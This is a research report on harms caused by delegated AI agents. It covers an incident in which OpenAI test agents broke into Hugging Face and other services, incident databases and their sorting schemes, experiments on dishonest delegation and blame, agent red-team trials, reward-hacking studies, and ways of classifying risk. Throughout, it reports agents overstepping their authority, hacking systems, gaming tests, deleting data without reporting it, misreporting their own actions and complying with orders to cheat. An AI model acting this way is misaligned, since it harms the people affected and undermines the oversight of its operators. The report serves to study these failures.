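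Many of the agents wrote that they were going beyond their task. In an excerpt that OpenAI published, one described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then continued because it might lead to a solution. A second stopped over the same worry, but resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go, which it treated as permission. A few refused, with one writing, "Clearly unethical. We won't." These remarks are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the agents wrote them before or during the action, without being asked to explain themselves. They still may not show everything that led to the behaviour.

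Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR's account gives no reason to doubt it. But people did tell the agents to break into software, and gave them impossible tasks. In late May, during training, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI restarted its tests a few days before the attack.

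Hugging Face had to respond to the intrusion before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered the public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, hired forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) gives the company's later count of more than 17,600 hacking actions.

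Hugging Face, which had no way to tell the intrusion from a crime, called the source an "attacker" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had also entered an application at Modal Labs, a cloud company. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they had entered accounts on four other services.

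OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, delayed its largest training run, began training its models to report impossible tasks instead of persisting with them, and promised closer monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for more, including $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

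OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, and by the company's own measurement the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the incident is a poor guide to what the same model would do for an ordinary customer. However, Replit's agent and PocketOS's agent were commercial products in ordinary use.

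METR acknowledges several limits to its outside investigation. Its researchers spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts, so many and so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR writes that the text notes any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's remedies, so the only account of those comes from OpenAI.

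### Sorting 695 incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the press. Wang and colleagues used the two best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" label, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records. They then removed duplicates and cases with no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents.

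The paper sorts these incidents into 12 kinds of failure, according to what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. Five kinds arise while the agent is working. Four concern what happens after an error, such as when nobody notices it or can undo it. The other three develop over time, such as when a permission for one purpose gradually extends to others. An incident can count under several kinds. The paper's examples include Replit for insufficient control, PocketOS for the lack of any chance to intervene, and Kiro for authority that spread too far.

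The OpenClaw case is an example of the largest group, boundary violations, in which an agent does more than the person thought they had delegated. Wang and colleagues found 261 of these. In a milder case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31.

The paper defines "agent" broadly and includes ordinary chatbots for comparison, so some of the 695 incidents did not involve delegation. In 453 incidents, which the paper calls low autonomy, the person took part in each of the system's contributions. The agent took the lead in the other 242, and only these resemble the cases above. The table lists the five kinds of failure that arise during the work, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

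| Failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Person unsure what the agent is or whom it represents | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Source of information unclear | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Agent's actions hard to see | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Agent hard to pause, redirect or limit | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Boundary violation | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |

Boundary violations make up the same share of both groups, but this is weak evidence about whether autonomy makes systems overstep, because the label covers very different events. In one low-autonomy case, a student asked an image program to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the size of their counts, and similarities should be treated with the same caution.

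Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.95 for the level of autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. Another careful reader of the same reports would probably sort them in much the same way, but high agreement doesn't correct for inaccurate reports or incidents the press never covered.

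The search also missed some cases, so 695 is not a complete count. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 qualified. If that proportion held for all 2,775, the two collections would contain about 230 more incidents. All 23 fit the existing 12 categories, which suggests that the list covers the main kinds of incident.

### Sorting by how the harm came about

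Wang and colleagues sort incidents by what the person could see and do, without considering whether anyone meant harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides incidents mainly by intent. Hoffmann derives six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database and checks them against a random sample of 200.

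| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | Yes |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | Yes |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Yes |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | No |
| Failures of human oversight | A person and a machine working together fail | No |
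| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has unintended consequences | No |

Integration harm is a useful category because it includes harms that occur without a malfunction. The careers ad that reached fewer women in Lambrecht and Tucker's test would probably belong there. The Kiro incident is harder to classify because the Financial Times describes an AI failure, while Amazon describes something closer to a failure of oversight. The count in each category would therefore depend on which account was believed by whoever classified the incidents.

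Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that outsiders seldom know how a company reached its decisions. In doubtful cases, Hoffmann classifies the harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is fair to the companies but probably overstates the share of unintentional harms.

The study also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, because many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Those systems have been used for longer and by more people, so they would account for many recorded incidents even if each were fairly safe. The attack on Hugging Face nine months later depended on abilities that few earlier systems had.

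### Why the counts are not rates

An incident database leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong, so it can't yield a rate. If reported incidents doubled from 50 to 100 in a year while the number of tasks people gave to agents rose from 10 million to 40 million, the rate would halve from 5 to 2.5 incidents per million tasks. The AI Incident Database grew from just over 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,505 the following June, but that growth alone doesn't show whether AI systems became more dangerous, more common or more newsworthy.

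The count of harmful cases is incomplete and hard to correct. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on X, where they had an audience. Kiro's outage became public only because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. A firm that restores a backup after a similar deletion without reporting it leaves no public record. Since the AI Incident Database depends on journalists, Hoffmann expects it to contain too many cases that attract attention or fit a current debate. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one of the two collections with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both.

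Entries can also preserve early errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that uses software to write entries from news reports. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", and *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records a permanent loss, though both customers got their data back. Adding up severity from such entries would overstate it. An entry on the Hugging Face incident written on 16 July would have contained a more serious error, because the evidence then available pointed to a deliberate attack by unknown people.

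The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Hoffmann notes that a single entry in the database may cover one event or several related ones. The Hugging Face break-in could be one incident, six if each affected service counts separately, or 700 if each agent does. Some harms never take the form of an incident that a journalist could report as happening at a particular time, such as a feed making a country's politics more hostile or two pricing programs ceasing to compete.

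The share of agents involved can be roughly estimated for the Hugging Face case. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent joined the message board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. These figures apply only to these tests, which had weakened safeguards and many tasks that no agent could complete. They also understate how readily agents would join if given the chance, because the total includes agents that never found the message board.

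## Experiments on people who delegate and on agents given broad goals

Incident reports rarely show what the operator wanted, or how often the same agent does the same job without trouble. Experimenters can study both questions by putting many people, or many agents, in the same situation and changing one thing at a time. The situations are artificial, but some of the results are large. People accept much more cheating when they can set a goal than when they must spell out the steps, and outsiders blame them less when they set a goal. In tests of agents, some models almost never cheat, while others cheat more than half the time.

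### Cheating by turning a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Most used a die-roll game, a long-established psychological measure of dishonesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports a number, and earns one cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest player earns 35 cents on average, and a player who always reports a six earns 60.

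In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported its own die rolls, and the other three had a program report for them. People in the rules group told the program which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. People in the examples group chose one of three data sets to train it on: honest reports, all sixes, or a mix of honest and inflated reports. People in the goal group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

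| How the rolls were reported | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | about 95% |
| By a program following explicit rules | about 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a program given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all, gave nearly the same figures for those who delegated. About half delegated regardless of the method available to them, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. So people did not seem to seek out vagueness, though they used it when they had it.

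Their explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone in the rules group who wants to cheat has to write down that a two should become a six, while someone with the dial doesn't have to write down a lie. Participants may also have misread the dial and taken "profit" for a legitimate setting. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made no real difference, though participants could still have assumed that any setting the experimenters offered was allowed. Misunderstanding is less of a concern for the training examples, because when the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do with each set, the most common answers were right.

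The dial also made it easy to cheat a little. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants with the dial cheated fully. Many of the others chose a setting between honesty and full cheating.

This complicates the idea of a harm that no one intended. A participant who turned the dial to profit did not choose any particular false report, but wanted money that only false reports could bring. In an incident record, that person would look the same as the owner of the subscription shop, who also gave no harmful instruction. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start. The drop from 75 to 15 per cent therefore suggests that about 60 people in 100 would accept some dishonesty when setting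 a dial that they would not write down as a rule.

An operator's claim that nobody intended the harm therefore needs testing. It would help to know whether the operator avoided a more explicit way of giving the instruction, and what they did once they learned how the system was reaching its goal. It also matters whether the goal could be met honestly. In the die-roll game, nobody could expect more than 35 cents without lying. But a shop can reduce cancellations by improving what it sells, so giving a system that broad goal is much weaker evidence of bad faith.

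### Agents that do not refuse

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll game, both for a human agent and for a language model. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, a far smaller share than with the dial. They did not ask for detectably more cheating from machines than from humans, so vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. Independent readers judged 40 per cent of the instructions to be dishonest. Some writers may have played down what they had asked for, or the readers may have seen requests for cheating that the writers did not intend.

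Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer of their instructions wanted. They and the language model GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, when the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, the model complied in 93 per cent of cases and the humans in 42 per cent. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The difference persisted when each kind of agent received instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from how people write to machines.

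A manager who hints at fraud normally needs an employee willing to act on the hint. Many people in these experiments refused, even though refusing could cost them money. Delegating to a model removes much of the protection that such refusals provide.

The researchers tried to restore it with three kinds of warning. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another pointed out that a false report of a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited false reports outright. They placed each either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The outright prohibition in the user's message worked best, but whoever writes it must foresee the particular form of cheating and name it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described the same difficulty with contracts.

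All four models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current products. GPT-4, the oldest, responded most readily to the warnings, which is a reason not to assume that newer models respond better.

### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tests whether giving an AI a vague goal also protects people from blame. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short invented story in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, which Brown had not asked it to do. Participants then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much each had caused the loss.

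In the first study, 50 readers rated the AI 80.4 on average for causing the loss, and Brown 42.2. They also thought the AI was more blameworthy than Brown and better able to foresee the result. A second study, with about 50 readers for each version, varied what Brown had done.

| What Brown did | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
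| Told the AI to make money | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The order reversed when Brown specified the hacking, even though the AI still carried it out. Whether he asked for money or merely talked about his ambitions made little difference. That is odd, because when he only talked about his ambitions he asked the AI for nothing, yet his blame score was still nearly 50. The ratings are clearly not shares of responsibility, and a middling score may mean little more than that a person was involved.

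Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, readers gave the human about 92 for causing the loss and the AI less than 30. Brown had scored 51 for giving the same vague instruction. When the AI told the human to hack the bank, the human again scored higher, about 83 to the AI's 57. So when one party orders the crime and the other commits it, people attribute more of the loss to the human in either role.

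Another study added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the company had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Readers rated the company about as causal as the AI. The AI's scores hardly changed, but Brown's fell significantly, even though this story also said that he had left the system unsupervised. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the company had run the tests, seen the danger and released the system anyway. Readers did not judge it significantly more causal or blameworthy than the company that had skipped the tests.

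Even the description of the software affected the result. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, Brown's score for causing the loss dropped from 51 to 25, although his conduct was the same. A company or journalist who describes an incident in terms of many technical components may therefore make the operator look less involved, even if the description is accurate.

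Together with the die-roll results, these ratings suggest that a vague instruction helps a person who secretly wants the harmful result. It makes cheating easier to live with, and it reduced the blame on Brown from 87 to 50. However, nothing in the story suggested that Brown had been vague on purpose. Readers might be much harsher on someone who could have given a more precise instruction but chose not to.

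There are good reasons not to predict court decisions from these studies. The story told readers exactly what happened and stated that the AI "took the initiative", wording that an opposing lawyer would fight over. Judges and jurors hear disputed evidence, apply legal rules, and know that their decision will cost somebody money. Real victims may also care less about who caused their loss than about who can repay it, and none of the readers had lost anything. (Whether people's blame is justified is a separate question.)

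### Twenty researchers and six agents

Experiments on the agents themselves range from open-ended trials, which find unexpected failures, to repeated tests, which measure how often a known kind of failure occurs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-ended trial of six agents set up with OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on the matplotlib volunteer. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated machine, an email account, a lasting memory and access to a group chat. It could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

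Some failures occurred without anyone being hostile. An agent called Ash published an account of its first week online and named six researchers in the laboratory without asking them. Ash had also agreed to keep a password secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, got her approval twice, and wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret email was gone, but it was still on the provider's server.

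In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep watch on a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete. The researcher was trying to provoke a loop, but an ordinary user might make the same request. A researcher also told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. The exchange wasted only about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models process text), but nothing in the setup would have ended it.

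Other failures came from deliberate pressure. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. An agent refused a direct request for a social security number but handed over the full email that contained it. After Ash had published the six names, one of those researchers used guilt over the mistake to pressure it, rejecting each remedy as too little. Ash eventually deleted records from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. Some attacks failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email, and one noticed an impostor who had copied its owner's display name.

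Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. A single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also found that the agents rarely pursued goals on their own, even when told to, and kept asking for detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. The trial is therefore better evidence about agents that cannot tell whose orders to follow than about agents that pursue a broad goal for weeks.

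### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a series of tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, measures a narrower kind of failure. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

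*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, lists further results: 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, a small-scale example of a negative side effect, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

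The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, but small differences near the top may be. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 per cent, as does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. An operator whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

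Agents that work in groups may behave worse than these rates suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated.

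Rejecting the cheat did little to stop it from spreading. In experiments that changed only the cheat's label, most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". The habit also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These results make the mass attack on Hugging Face seem less of a fluke.

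The 33 per cent figure calls for some caution, because telling an agent that passing the visible tests is enough comes close to giving it permission to cheat. Like the dial in the die-roll game, the instruction defines what counts as success without mentioning cheating.

### A wrong goal or no goal at all

An agent that cheats 94 per cent of the time is at least predictable. Other failures look haphazard, and the two call for different remedies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities, measured which kind is more common. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

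error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the subscription shop tells its agent to offer every wavering customer a $10 discount.

| What the agent offers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
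|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 every time | $16 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| $4 or $16, equally often | $10 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| $10 or $18, equally often | $14 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.5 |

The first two agents are equally wrong on this measure, but only the first acts as though it had a different target. A manager could correct the first agent by finding out why it prefers $16, but the second has no preference to correct.

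Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Models often reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long ones were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as inconsistent as the smaller models or more so, but that trend was noisy.

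Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would reassure people who fear a capable system that works patiently against its makers, but it would be less reassuring for PocketOS, where a single deletion did all the damage. Averaging several attempts at a question reduces incoherence, but this method can't be applied to an action such as deleting a database, because the first attempt already does the damage.

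Inconsistent results also don't prove that an agent has no goal. The measure records whether outcomes vary, and an agent can pursue one wrong goal in many ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did many different things, yet METR found that most seemed to have the same aim. A measure of their separate actions could have scored them as incoherent. The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* also had known right answers and mostly offered no tempting shortcut. Vaid's experiments did offer one, and the failures there were highly systematic. The most likely explanation is that both kinds of failure occur, with errors varying when a task is hard and becoming systematic when the agent can see a loophole.

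### How closely the tests resemble real use

Gray Swan's scenarios and Vaid's shared records resemble office work more than a die-roll game does, but they contain loopholes because the experimenters were looking for cheating. An ordinary task may have no loophole, or one that no tester has thought of. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, which were designed to measure what models can do rather than to catch cheating.

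A low score can also mislead. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has only taught a model to do well on tests of good behaviour. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but a model could still learn to recognise the general style of such a test.

Test results also depend on what surrounds the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. The risk also depends on the access a customer gives the model. A model with a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent and a password that can delete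 live data is more dangerous than one with a rate of 8 per cent and no such access.

User reports give a rough idea of what the tests leave out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from public posts and uses a language model to sort them by type and severity. About 79 per cent describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 per cent describe severe harm. Overeagerness is the largest named category, at 43 per cent, while reward hacking accounts for only 6 per cent. Tests for cheating may therefore measure a fairly small part of what goes wrong in practice. But users can report only what they notice, and a deleted file is much easier to notice than a test that an agent passed by cheating.

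## Misuse, misalignment, mistake or structure: how these harms are classified

Writers on AI risk usually classify harms by cause, because different causes call for different remedies. For years, most used only two classes, misuse and accident. Harms from delegated systems don't fit well into either class, since the operator intended no harm and the system may have done exactly what it was told to do. Critics have proposed adding classes, replacing the existing ones, or not using classes.

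### What the two-way split was for

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described dividing risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field. In their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people, as with fake videos meant to disrupt an election. Analysts concerned about misuse try to keep powerful tools from such people, for example by reviewing research before publication. An accident occurs when a system behaves in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. The usual remedies for accidents are technical, such as making a system's behaviour easier to understand.

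Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that follows its user more faithfully is also more useful to a criminal. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, but someone who doesn't distinguish misalignment from misuse might not notice it.

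The subscription shop from the start of this report does not fit neatly into the split between misuse and accident. The shop did not misuse its agent, because it never wanted to distress anyone. But the agent reduced cancellations, as instructed, so an engineer looking for unintended behaviour would find none. The case is an "accident" only if the word means any harm that nobody wanted. That definition also covers Knight Capital's faulty update and the Flash Crash, which would have needed very different precautions.

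### Adding structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly object that both classes draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Better vision software would not have removed the pressure they felt to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

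Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, based on the assumption that changing one party's behaviour often leaves the risk largely unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Incentives can lead people to use AI dangerously, as at Uber. AI can also change incentives and cause harm without malfunctioning. Some historians think railways did this before the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The remedies are collective, such as regulation, liability rules and international norms.

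In the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author warn against treating the structural perspective as a third category beside misuse and accident. Nearly any harm has some structural causes, so it makes more sense to ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed than to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post describes the Uber crash as both structural and an accident. One reader objected to this description, arguing that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe without the brake.

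### Does "accident" excuse people?

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) makes the same complaint. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) Krueger argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when developers should have seen it coming, and some probably did. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests malicious intent, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Such people are negligent or reckless, which neither category covers.

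Some writers use the word as Krueger describes. In *AI Accidents*, for example, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn about fragile tools that can "unpredictably fail". That description does not fit Facebook's feed after 2019. The feed was working as designed, and the company's staff had described its effects in writing.

Commenters on Krueger's post disagreed about what the word "accident" implies. John Wentworth said that in industry an "accident" is usually an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, and Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was the more forgiving term. Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem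 sounds like one in which no particular person did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the structural account people would just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

Rob Bensinger defended a narrower distinction, between bad outcomes that the developers intended and those they did not. If someone uses an AI system to try to become a dictator and loses control of it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because that person's intentions no longer affect what happens. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. Bensinger also doubted that "recklessness" would be a better label than "accident", since researchers who don't feel reckless would think the warning didn't apply to them.

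Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe involves a villain. By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that these two categories don't work well for existential risks. If two countries at war each use AI to win and everyone dies in the crossfire, both systems did what their generals wanted, and neither word fits. Byrnes still saw a "pretty solid" line between systems that do what their designers intended and systems that do what their designers never wanted. Krueger doubted even this, because it would be odd to say that the designers in the war example intended everyone's death, and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, much as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think of contracts.

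Part of this dispute is about a word, as Byrnes suspected, and people could settle that part by saying "unintended" instead, which Krueger also preferred. Krueger's remaining point seems right for the harms in this report, because "nobody intended it" can be true of harm from both a shop in its first week and a shop with forty complaints in its inbox.

### When people get what they wanted

Grace (2020) describes a case in which the usual classes of harm all seem to apply at once. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his company thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. Eventually the systems devote all available resources to keeping businesses like Bob's nominally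 successful, which makes the future worthless.

This looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly chose his own gain over everyone else's future. It also looks like misalignment, because the outcome serves the systems' strange aims. Legislators may also have caused it by accident, by leaving such a decision to people like Bob. Grace concludes that many choices together produce an outcome, so it can be a mistake to look for the one party whose values produced it.

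The same thing could happen today on a smaller scale if two sellers install pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, as programs did in simulations by Calvano and colleagues. Both sellers get the profit they asked for, and their customers pay more. An operator who gains from a harm has little reason to look for it, and a classification based only on whether the operator intended harm leaves out this incentive.

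### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. The paper groups risks by the kind of remedy each needs.

| Area | How the harm arises | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes the system do harm, against the developer's intent | Restrict access to dangerous abilities, monitor users |
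| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | Supervise training better, limit and monitor the system |
| Mistake | The system does harm through a short series of outputs without knowing it | Improve the system, check its actions before they take effect, release it in stages |
| Structural risk | Several parties interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm | Create new norms and institutions |

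The paper states that this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should usually stop them from becoming catastrophes. That is reasonable for a threat to humanity, but a smaller harm can be a disaster for an operator with one database.

The distinction between misalignment and mistake depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. A loan-scoring model that marks down members of a minority is misaligned in this sense. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the system's surroundings, the harm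 is a mistake. An example is a chatbot that jokes about death with no way to know that the user is at a funeral.

### Two schemes from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses three groups: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It too warns that the groups overlap and are not exhaustive. Malfunctions range from an agent's everyday errors to scenarios in which AI escapes human control. They also include failures that arise when several agents interact, even though each agent may be working properly. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so its groups were not designed to classify a 2010 trading program.

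Many official schemes still fit agents poorly. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most frameworks for managing the risks of general-purpose AI give limited attention to the particular problems of agents.

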